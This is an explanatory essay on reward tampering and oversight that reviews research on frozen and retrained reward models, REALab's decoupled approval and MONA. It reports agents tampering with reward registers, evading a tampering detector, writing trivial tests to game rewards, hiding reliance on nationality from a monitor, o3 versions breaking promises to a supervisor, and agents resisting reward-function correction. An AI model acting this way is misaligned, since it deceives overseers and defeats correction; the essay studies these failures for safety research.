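Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes reward. He solved it by having the agent judge every predicted future by its current reward function. At time $k$, the agent maximizes $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, in which the reward function $\Theta_t$ can change over time. An agent that starts with the wrong settings then gains nothing by flipping the diamond setting, because its current reward function still subtracts a point for each diamond.

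The reward function can still change between steps, so the agent may haul rocks into the goal area and later haul them out again. An agent that anticipates such a change has a reason to prevent it. Visiting the user would make it gather diamonds, which scores badly under its current reward function. In the diagram, the path runs from today's action through tomorrow's reward function to tomorrow's action, and then to a state evaluated by today's reward function. The remedy therefore removes the incentive to rewrite the reward function but leaves an incentive to preserve it, including its mistakes. In the table, this agent does worse than the one that tampers.

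An agent can also ignore later changes to its reward function and plan as if it would keep choosing actions by its current one, even though it won't. The future reward function then doesn't affect its plan, so it has no incentive to influence that function. It walks into the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. But it has no reason to seek the user out, so it receives the correction only if the user is on its route or comes to it.

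These results assume that the reward function scores states of the world, not later versions of itself, and that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect the function, for example, an agent may gain by changing it to look more cooperative. For the anticipating agent, the results also assume that changes in the function carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent may provoke a correction just to learn from the user's reaction.

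Everitt and colleagues don't recommend one version for every case. An agent that anticipates changes to its reward function protects a good one from accidents, while an agent that ignores them lets the user fix a bad one. Developers may also be choosing between the two without noticing when they pick a learning algorithm. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent goes on to take, may produce agents that anticipate changes. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action at every later step, may produce agents that ignore them.

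### Learning from feedback the agent can't influence

An agent that ignores later changes can't prepare for them. The other remedies let the agent plan for what it will learn, but make the expected result of that learning independent of its actions.

In direct learning, the agent maximizes the intended reward function, which it can't observe, and treats the user's feedback as evidence about that function. Misleading the user is then pointless, since it would change the evidence but not the reward function. The agent's only remaining incentive to influence the feedback is to make it more informative, which is mostly welcome but could extend to interrogating the user by force.

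Direct learning also requires the designers to specify how feedback relates to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so can't learn the relationship from experience. Designers often assume that the user acts more or less rationally toward the goal, but this assumption poorly describes feedback that the agent has already corrupted. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

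The counterfactual version avoids that specification. The agent predicts which reward function it would have learned if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and maximizes that function. In the gridworld, the harmless policy is to walk to the user and stay there. For the clinic, it might be to send the owner a plain list of finished jobs every Friday. The assistant would then serve the preferences the owner would have had without a week of flattery.

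This requires the agent to predict accurately what would have happened. It can also lead the agent to ignore requests prompted by its own actions. Suppose the assistant opens a wall, and the owner sees damp behind it and asks for a change of plan. Nobody would have opened the wall under the harmless policy, so the assistant may disregard the request. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by making the agent ignore possible changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can then switch it off without the agent resisting.

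### A frozen model still has inputs

All of these remedies protect the reward function or the feedback behind it. Freezing the reward model is a simpler way to protect the feedback, but it doesn't stop an agent from overwriting the file that contains the model. An agent might be able to do this even from inside a video game, since some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code with the right sequence of moves.

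Freezing a reward function does not stop an agent from tampering with the function's inputs. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination and stops driving. The reward function is intact and correctly gives full reward for arriving, but the location it receives is false. The frozen model in the clinic still rewarded a false entry on the dashboard for the same reason.

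An agent's own need for information can restrain input tampering. If the car steers by the same GPS signal that determines its reward, corrupting the signal makes driving harder. The clinic's assistant has no such restraint, because it can know that the inspection hasn't happened and still enter it as done.

Bill Hibbard proposed another remedy in 2012, which uses this gap by having the reward function score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An assistant that types "done" still believes that nobody has inspected the wiring, so the entry doesn't increase its reward. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, which becomes difficult if it stays fixed while the agent keeps learning. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One version of its predictive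 model might encode this as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function built for the first encoding would encourage the opposite behavior under the second.

### What freezing costs

A frozen model also keeps its mistakes, and these matter more as the agent's behavior moves away from the training data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more data of the same kind doesn't help. People compare responses from an initial model, $\pi^1$, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Training against that reward model produces later models $\pi^i$, whose responses look less and less like the ones people compared. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the best reward-model parameters for responses from $\pi^1$, let $\theta^*$ be the best for responses from $\pi^i$, and let $L^{\pi^i}$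 measure prediction error on the latter. Then

$$L^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \geq L^{\pi^i}(\theta^*),$$

and the two sides are typically equal only at the first training step. The reward model can't reproduce human judgment everywhere, so it fits best where it has data. Even unlimited comparisons of responses from $\pi^1$ would leave a gap.

Ackermann and colleagues' remedy needs no new feedback. They periodically retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs of responses that the current model is more likely to produce. They tested it on summarization with a one-billion-parameter language model, using a large reward model in place of human judges. Standard training produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and the reweighted version reached 73.6%, averaged over three runs.

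Only part of this improvement comes from the better reward model. Standard training penalizes the language model for drifting from $\pi^1$, and Ackermann and colleagues also replaced $\pi^1$ in this penalty with the latest model after each round. In a separate single-run comparison, changing the penalty alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and adding the reweighting raised it to 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came from the penalty change.

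### Updating the model during training

Larger differences appear when the updates bring in new information. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models on 10,000 math problems, using a reward model that sees the correct answer alongside the attempted solution. One version kept the reward model fixed. In the other, at each step, a rule-based checker picked a correct solution, another language model rewrote it to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model was trained to tell the two apart.

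The fixed reward model was about 89% accurate on a test of such judgments, and training against it still failed. Around step 120 its scores rose to nearly the maximum while accuracy on one math benchmark fell from 58% to below 52%. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 38.50% before training, 24.80% after training with the fixed reward model, and 42.69% with the updated one. For a slightly larger Qwen model, the published averages are 54.93%, 38.91% and 58.02%. (The five scores listed for the fixed reward model average only about 29%, so the collapse was probably worse than the published average suggests.)

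The updating depended on a source of labels that the language model couldn't influence. In a preliminary test, 96% of the solutions that the checker marked correct were in fact correct. Using the checker alone as the reward worked almost as well as updating the reward model, with averages of 42.19% and 57.48%. So the experiment is good evidence against the fixed model, but it provides little evidence about tasks that have no checker.

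Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied a set-up closer to ordinary feedback. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the latest language model's responses, retrained the reward model and trained the language model again. A separate reward model with seven billion parameters supplied the preferences in place of a human, and they ran most set-ups eight times. In the first round, the true score turned negative once the language model reached a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at that distance. Combining the feedback from all rounds worked best, and most methods improved little after the third round.

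Retraining the reward model did not reliably correct a language model that had already learned to exploit an earlier reward model. When each round continued from the previous round's language model, the average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most robust choice.

A single correction may not be enough either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write mental health counseling replies, using a reward model built on psychologists' preferences. With the reward model fixed, the score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by step 200, while the reward kept rising. About 60% of replies eventually began with "Okay".

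Baldo and colleagues then added about 15,000 comparisons that marked down the tricks they had found, retrained the reward model once, and started again. The benchmark score rose and fell as before, and most of the tricks were new. Accuracy on the reward model's own test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%.

Continual correction did better. Every five steps, a separate language model read a sample of replies and could write a penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seemed to favor. The reward became

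$$r_t = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of active penalties the reply triggers}),$$

with the original reward model left unchanged. The benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80. *EvoRubrics* (2026) reports a similar advantage for written scoring criteria that change along with the model over criteria fixed in advance.

However, *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that criteria that change during training adapt only to behavior the model has already produced. That is acceptable for a reply that begins with "Okay", which developers can penalize next time, but less reassuring when the behavior is closing a wall over bad wiring.

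### Why these results don't contradict the diagrams

Retraining the reward model appears as a danger in the diagrams but mostly helps in the experiments, partly because the experiments leave out the person whom the agent might influence. Hong and colleagues used a checker, Wolf and colleagues used a fixed model as the judge, and Ackermann and colleagues reused old labels. Their results show that retraining can repair a reward model's errors, but not what happens when the agent can mislead the human raters.

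The other part is how these systems assign credit. In Hong and colleagues' training, the current reward model scores each solution, and the solution gets no credit for how it affects later versions of the reward model. The clinic's assistant lost 3 points in week one for its misleading report but collected 9 in the weeks after. Without credit for those later weeks, the report would only have lost it points. This kind of training therefore seems closer to the gridworld agent that ignores later changes than to the one that avoids the user, although none of these experiments tested that. A retrained reward model becomes more dangerous when the same agent keeps learning during deployment and its objective adds up rewards across the updates.

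### Which reward model approval is up against

In the diagrams, one argument for approval is that reward modeling has a path through the feedback. That argument holds only if the reward model is retrained, the feedback comes from someone the agent can influence, and the agent's objective extends past the next update. If the reward model is frozen, the argument for approval has to rest on the model's inputs instead, such as the clinic's dashboard.

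The opposite ranking, in which a frozen model is safer than approval from an owner the assistant can flatter, also holds only if the model still scores the assistant's current behavior accurately. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues and by Baldo and colleagues, the models stopped being accurate within 200 training steps. A frozen model may keep its advantage in incentives long after it has stopped rewarding good work.

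A reward model that keeps learning from labels the agent can't influence partly avoids both problems. The clinic's developers could retrain their model on the inspection certificates in the city's files, which would correct its errors without relying on the owner's opinion. This only works for the parts of the job that an inspector certifies, which don't include whether the waiting room is pleasant.

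Developers of approval-directed agents face the same choice whenever they train a model to predict the owner's ratings. A frozen model becomes less accurate as the assistant's proposals change, while in a model that keeps training on the owner's latest ratings, the assistant's influence on the owner affects later scores. If one study compares a frozen model of approval with a retrained model of outcomes, or a retrained model of approval with a frozen model of outcomes, it therefore can't separate the effect of what people rate from the effect of when they rate it.

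## Approval given before the action can affect it: the REALab experiments

To isolate the effect of a rating's timing, an experiment must keep the kind of feedback the same. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) ran such an experiment at DeepMind, an AI laboratory, and reported it in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They gave several agents the same simulated overseer and changed only which action the overseer rated. It was the first test of tampering incentives in agents controlled by deep neural networks. The agents collected apples in a simulated room, so the experiment is now mostly of historical interest, but the paper also contains a proof that still applies.

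### Asking about one action and taking another

The simplest way to get a rating before the action can affect it is human-in-the-loop approval. The agent describes a proposed action and acts only after the overseer has scored it. If the clinic's assistant proposes to mark the inspection as done, the owner scores that proposal while the dashboard is still accurate. The overseer can also block proposals with low scores. But the agent has to wait for a person at every step, which makes the scheme impractical.

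Decoupled approval removes the wait. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, the probabilities it gives to the available actions. It takes the first action, $a$, and asks the overseer about the second, $k$. Training then applies the rating to $k$, not $a$, making $k$ more or less likely. The two actions sometimes match by chance. This is a form of Christiano's approval direction with a particular rule for choosing which action to ask about.

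Strictly speaking, decoupled approval isn't advance approval. By the time the owner answers, the assistant may already have made a false entry, and that entry may distort the answer. But the distortion affects the rating of whatever action the assistant happened to ask about, so it doesn't favor false entries in particular. (Counterfactual oracles use a related separation.)

### Why a constant distortion cancels

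Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the overseer's true rating of action $k$ in situation $s$, and let $c$ be the distortion caused by the action the agent took. The agent receives $\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c$ and updates its parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing $k$. The gradient points in the direction that makes $k$ more likely, so a higher rating pushes the policy further that way. This is an ordinary policy-gradient update, except that it uses $k$ in place of the action taken.

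Leaving out the step size, the average update splits into two parts:

$$E[\tilde d\, \nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)] = E[\delta(s,k)\, \nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)] + E[c]\; E[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)].$$

The first part is the update that undistorted ratings would produce. The second is a product of two averages because $c$ depends on $a$, which the agent drew independently of $k$. Its last factor is zero:

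$$E[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)] = \sum_k \pi(k \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla \pi(k \mid s)}{\pi(k \mid s)} = \nabla \sum_k \pi(k \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Since the probabilities add up to 1, no update can make every action more likely. Adding the same bonus to every rating therefore has no effect on average.

For the clinic, suppose the assistant chooses only between honest work and a false entry, which the owner would rate 6 and 2. Suppose also that a false entry adds 5 points to any rating the owner gives that week:

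| Action taken | Rating if it asks about honest work | Rating if it asks about the false entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest work | 6 | 2 |
| False entry | 11 | 7 |

Under ordinary approval, the assistant always asks about the action it took, so it compares 6 for honest work with 7 for false entries and learns to make false entries. Under decoupled approval, it compares the averages of the two columns. If it makes false entries half the time, those averages are 8.5 for honest work and 4.5 for false entries. Honest work leads by 4 at any other frequency too, because false entries raise both columns equally.

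The owner doesn't have to recognize tampering for this to work. If the owner saw nothing wrong with a false entry and rated it 6 as well, decoupled training would leave the assistant indifferent, while ordinary approval would favor the false entry by 5 points. The distortion still makes individual updates noisier, which presumably slows learning.

Uesato and colleagues also proved that a decoupled version of Q-learning converges to the right ranking of actions under the same assumption. They generated 1,000 small random tasks, each with ten states, four actions and distortions larger than the rewards. The decoupled policy-gradient agent earned more than 80% of the overseer's return in every task, while the agent trained with ordinary approval did so in 35% of them.

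### When the distortion depends on the question

The proof assumes that the distortion is the same whichever action the overseer is rating. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings because some actions are "self-aggrandizing", meaning that they raise their own ratings. The flattery in the earlier example did this, raising only its own rating from 1 to 8, while honest work was rated 6.

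Suppose the assistant chooses between these two and flatters the owner with probability $p$. Under decoupled approval, the average rating for flattery is $1 + 7p$, the same expression as in the earlier case of an assistant predicting its own behavior. Training therefore favors honest work as long as $p$ is below 5/7. Under ordinary approval, flattery is rated 8 and honest work 6, so training favors flattery whatever $p$ is. Decoupling still helps here, but only if the assistant starts out reasonably honest. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspected that the guarantee might survive if the agent seldom chooses self-aggrandizing actions, but they left the proof to later work.

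The question itself can also influence a human overseer, who has to read it. The mathematical model excludes this effect, because in it only the action taken changes the environment. If the assistant asks whether it should spend the week telling the owner how shrewdly they have run the refit, the owner may feel flattered before answering. The distortion then depends on $k$ even if the assistant goes on to do honest work, and the second part of the average update no longer splits into a product. Human-in-the-loop approval has the same weakness.

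Decoupling also makes it harder for the overseer to give accurate ratings, which the proof assumes. The agent usually does something other than what it asked about, so the overseer has to imagine consequences that never happen. Simulated continuations could help, but they bring outcomes back into the rating. An accurate rating also depends on what the agent would do next. Opening a wall to check for damp is a good idea only if the agent will close it properly afterward, so the right rating changes as the agent learns.

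### Apples and movable blocks

Most simulators for reinforcement learning deliver rewards through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect, which makes tampering impossible. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a platform without that channel. Feedback reaches the agent through "registers", which are physical objects in the simulated room. A typical register consists of two blocks, and the distance between them along one axis encodes a number. The agent corrupts the next reading if it moves one block, and every later reading if it moves the other.

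In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent moves around a large room, which it sees from a first-person view. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 is behind a door, which the agent unlocks by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

The overseer in these experiments was a neural network. It came from an agent that had already learned the task with secure access to the true rewards, and it rated each action by the total reward it expected to follow, relative to the average over all the actions available. It had no training in recognizing tampering. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the register's reading ever differed from the intended number by more than 10. They trained most agents twice, with different random seeds, and averaged the results over 5,000 episodes:

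| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row is the baseline. That agent gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is presumably accidental, and the decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often. Decoupling lowered the tampering rate by 14 percentage points for Q-learning and by 12 for policy gradients. Tampering rates for the approval agents varied by less than 3 points between seeds, so two seeds are probably enough to show that the effect is real. The policy-gradient agent's return rose from 13.4 to 13.7,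 which is well within the variation between seeds, so decoupling did not detectably improve its performance on the task.

Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from switching to ordinary approval, before decoupling was added. The standard agent went straight to the registers and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The agents with ordinary approval maximized only the immediate rating, so they had no reason to look for a register. They collected apples as intended, but if their route passed a register, they threw it or carried it off. Similarly, the clinic's assistant would make a false entry if the dashboard were already open, but it wouldn't spend Monday getting the password.

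However, the switch to approval changed the feedback as well as the agent's time horizon. The overseer's ratings already contained the solution to the task, which the standard agent had to discover from rewards. The gap between returns of 1.0 and 13.7 therefore overstates the benefit of avoiding tampering.

In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the overseer was trained with a penalty for tampering. Standard reinforcement learning agents tampered in 68% of episodes, but every approval agent, decoupled or not, did so in 3% or fewer. Decoupling seems to matter mainly when the overseer can't tell that an action is tampering.

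### How far the comparison reaches

None of these agents learned from a reward model. The standard agent was trained on the true reward function, which scored the task correctly, but the scores passed through blocks that the agent could move. A frozen reward model stored out of the agent's reach might avoid that problem but add errors of its own. So the results support decoupled approval over ordinary approval, and both over standard reinforcement learning with an exposed reward channel, but they don't show that approval is safer than reward modeling.

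One other agent in the experiment did have a learned, frozen component in its score. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering, subtracted a penalty from the reward based on the network's estimate, and ended the episode whenever the estimate passed 50%. When tested on a tampering agent that wasn't in its training data, the network detected every episode with tampering. But when a new agent trained against the detector, it learned to alternate between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector. Its mean return was 1.2. The frozen reward models in the previous section's experiments failed in much the same way.

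REALab also suits decoupled approval fairly well. Kumar and colleagues note that their registers allow only relatively simple tampering, such as shifting every later reading by a constant, which is much like the distortion that cancels in the proof. An agent can't, for example, permanently raise the ratings of one action. The tampering rates also depend on the layout of the room. In several experiments the agents never discovered tampering when the registers were too far from the apples, so the researchers adjusted the distance. The rates are useful for comparing agents in the same room, but not for estimating how often a deployed system would tamper.

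### Whether a trained agent pursues its score

The influence diagrams describe an agent that maximizes its utility, but a trained network does whatever its training reinforced. It may have learned to collect apples without representing ratings at all, so it is reasonable to object to inferring its incentives from a diagram. Part of this objection is that the learning algorithm may not push the agent toward the score in the diagram.

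Q-learning estimates each action's rating and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The decoupled version needs a correction that makes updates larger for actions the agent seldom asks about. When Uesato and colleagues removed the correction, tampering rose from 12% to 19% of episodes, although the overseer gave the same feedback.

The reason is that $a$ and $k$ are independent only as long as the policy stays fixed. Suppose a false entry at the clinic now adds 10 points to every rating. The assistant makes false entries 10% of the time in the first half of training and 90% of the time in the second. Within each half, honest work leads by 4 on average, 7 to 3 in the first and 15 to 11 in the second. But most questions about honest work come from the first half, when ratings are low, and most questions about false entries come from the second, when ratings are high. If the assistant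 simply averages all the ratings it received for each action, honest work gets

$$0.9 \times 7 + 0.1 \times 15 = 7.8,$$

and the false entry gets

$$0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 11 = 10.2.$$

Giving the rare questions more weight restores the lead of 4 points.

Uesato and colleagues tested this explanation in a tiny environment with one good action and one tampering action, training each type of agent 100 times. With the correction, the agent favored the good action for more than 80% of training in 98 runs, compared with 15 runs without it and none under ordinary approval. This is stronger evidence than the 7-point difference in Unlock Door, which comes from two seeds. A diagram of a single decision can't reveal this kind of failure, because it looks the same with and without the correction.

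### Testing what a trained model responds to

The other part of the objection concerns the trained model's goal. A model that aims for a high score and a model that aims to do what its developers intended behave identically as long as the intended behavior scores highest. To distinguish them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what language models believed about their grader, the process that scores their outputs (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

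They train two copies of a model on thousands of fabricated documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one way of writing a loop in Python and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way around. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a model uses style $f$ after reading that the grader wants $f$ and the other party doesn't, the measure is

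$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The opposing party is there because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users share it and change its style to help them. Højmark and colleagues avoid stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognize the prompt as a test.

They applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 language model, all from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU law. Preferences among those three parties changed comparatively little, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to whatever the documents described.

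The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives figures for a case where honesty is at stake. A model promises a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish a coding task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
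| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late version mostly broke its promise when it believed the leadership wanted honesty and the grader didn't. How often it broke the promise differed by 78 points between the two beliefs, up from 16 in the early version. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

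Two checks suggest that the method measures something real. The first used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one of the style choices, the gap in the grader's favor was 33 points for the ordinary version of the first model and 86 for the version that cheats. For the second model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. For the second check, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please one party. The method usually identified the right one, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests.

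The evidence for the trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. These results are still fairly good evidence against the strong form of the objection, that trained models don't respond to scores as such, because at least one model did, and more so after more training.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when reinforcement learning favors thinking about reward over habits that happen to earn it. It hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, since a habit that works in one task may be useless in the next. If that is right, REALab agents, which were trained only to collect apples, are a poor guide to what a general-purpose assistant would learn to want, and the diagrams may fit the assistant better.

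Even then, a reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about the score, which may be wrong. OpenAI describes how a model can correctly recognize an alignment evaluation and still wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following dangerous instructions. Similarly, an approval-directed assistant might believe that the owner rewards a green dashboard when the owner rates honest work highest.

Reward-seeking is also a problem for decoupled approval. The proof shows that training doesn't reinforce tampering on average, but a model that already wants high ratings could still gain from it. In the clinic table, a false entry raises every rating by 5 points, so an assistant that cares about the number it receives has a reason to make one. Training would discourage this wherever the assistant could tamper, because it would also ask about false entries and the owner would rate them lower. An opportunity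 that first appears after training is more worrying, and neither group of researchers tested one. Human-in-the-loop approval is somewhat safer here, because an action can't change a rating that the overseer has already given, although it can still change the next one.

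## Approval computed from outcomes: the MONA experiments

An overseer who rates an action in advance has to estimate where it will lead, and the most accurate way is usually to play the task out and look at the result. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA, their approval-based scheme, on three main tasks, and in all three it prevented cheating that ordinary reinforcement learning produced. However, the cheating returned in one task when they computed the approval by playing the task out.

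### What each action gets credit for

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. A reward hack is behavior that scores well but the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. It is multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, the clinic's assistant might ask on Monday for permission to edit inspection records, which sounds harmless, and use it on Thursday to mark the wiring as inspected.

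Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, while MONA credits it only with the immediate reward $r^I_i$ and the overseer's approval $r^A_i$. Suppose the assistant loses 1 point on Monday by requesting permission and gains 5 extra points on Thursday from the false entry. Ignoring the discount, ordinary training credits the request with a net gain of 4 points. MONA credits it with a loss of 1 point, unless the owner thinks the request will be useful. MONA therefore discourages the request even if the owner doesn't foresee the false entry, as long as the owner has no particular reason to rate the request above other uses of the hour.

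Farquhar and colleagues drew both designs as causal influence diagrams and applied the path test. In their diagram of ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the current state, each state affects the next one, and each state affects its own reward:

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

All these rewards are utility nodes, so the agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from step $i$ to the end. In the MONA diagram, the only utility nodes for $a_i$ are $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$. Their Theorem 3.1 therefore limits a MONA agent's control incentives to the current state and these two scores. The action still changes later states, but no path leads from them to a utility node.

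The theorem doesn't apply if the overseer bases the approval on what happened later, because the diagram then needs an arrow from the later states to $r^A_i$.

The clinic's assistant still has an incentive to manipulate the source of approval, because it can gain by making today's proposal sound better than it is. It can't gain by spending March making the owner more likely to give high ratings in April, unless its March messages earn high ratings themselves. This is an advantage over a system that collects reward across the whole period. But each option in the earlier clinic table took a week and received one score, so MONA treats that week as a single step, and the theorem doesn't protect against the flattery in the table.

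### Tests, loans and a camera

In each task, Farquhar and colleagues trained one agent with MONA and another with ordinary reinforcement learning. They gave both agents the same rewards, but ordinary training also credited early steps for later rewards.

In the first step of the two-step coding task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, read a programming problem in plain English and wrote ten tests for it. It then wrote code and earned reward for the fraction of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. A fixed language model rated the tests for validity and correctness but was not instructed to check how much of the problem they covered. This setup imitates developers relying partly on the agent to specify what good work would be. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement in training by telling it that it was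 a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions.

They ran each method with ten random seeds. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. One problem asked for a list in sorted order. The ordinary agent's only test used a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the input unchanged, whereas the MONA agent's code sorted the list. The ordinary agent got higher measured rewards, but the MONA agent did better on tests that neither had seen.

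The gain from cheating could be tiny. Leaving out the call to the sorting function saved eight characters, which was worth 0.016 points at the length penalty of 0.002 points per character. With proper tests, the shorter code would have failed. The trivial tests were correct, so the agent lost no reward in the test-writing step for writing them. In the transcripts, the agents' tests also differed before the cheating became obvious. After 300 to 400 steps, both agents wrote reasonable code for capitalizing the first and last letters of each word in a string, but the ordinary agent tested it only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

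However, trivial tests would seem to earn full marks for correctness under MONA too. In episode 43 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the MONA agent didn't write them. Lindner answered that nothing in MONA's training pushed the agent toward trivial tests, and that the language model rating the tests probably gave thorough ones somewhat higher ratings. The team never tried a rater that scored correctness alone. Both agents had the same rater, so the rater doesn't explain the difference between them. But if a rater scores a good step and the setup for a hack equally, the choice between them under MONA depends on the habits the model started with.

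In the loan task, the agent summarized an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. A monitor penalized references to nationality in the summary. By design, the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct label 70% of the time and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without nationality was

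$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

Over five seeds, the MONA agent reached roughly that score, and the ordinary agent scored well above it. The monitor penalized almost nothing in either agent's summaries. To test whether nationality caused the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the correct label the same. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

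The loan task is better evidence about crediting early steps for later rewards than about the effects of training against a monitor, because the monitor may not have taught the ordinary agent to hide its use of nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid its use of it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was probably reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

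MONA's protection also has a gap here, because it rewards the decision step for using any trace of the applicant's nationality that a summary might contain by accident. When Filan raised this, Lindner guessed that the training had been too weak, or the model not good enough, for the model to pick up such traces, and that with stronger training it might.

The camera task takes place on a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers want exactly one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box enter. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step, so it can score higher by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. The point for the second box offsets the penalty for 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts at most 50. By the designers' own standard, the second box loses a point, which cancels the point for the first.

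In this task, the researchers computed approval as the score that a policy already doing the job properly could expect from the position the agent had reached, sometimes with random noise added. They also varied how many steps ahead the training looked. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent never learned to block the camera, but with long horizons it did. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without any hacking.

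They repeated the comparison with neural networks in place of exact calculation. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from the released data:

| Training | Blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes | Behaves as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA won only because its agent never tried blocking the camera by starting training from a policy that always cheated. MONA still learned the intended behavior, in about as many steps as it took from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changed what training rewarded as well as what the agent explored. The 99.9% figure is weaker evidence about how well MONA would work in practice, because the overseer in this task effectively knew the correct answers.

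In another experiment, two language model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents tried various ways of colluding and never settled on one, so the experiment didn't show whether MONA would prevent collusion.

### When approval came from a frozen model

The approval in the loan task was crude, since it checked for one fault and ignored whether the summary was useful. Developers might reasonably prefer to measure usefulness directly. Farquhar and colleagues tried this by having a frozen model make the loan decision from each summary, then using the score of that decision as the summary's approval. The approach is related to decoupled approval, and it looks fairly safe because the frozen model never learns, so the agent can't train it, and the summary gets no credit for anything the agent itself does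 later.

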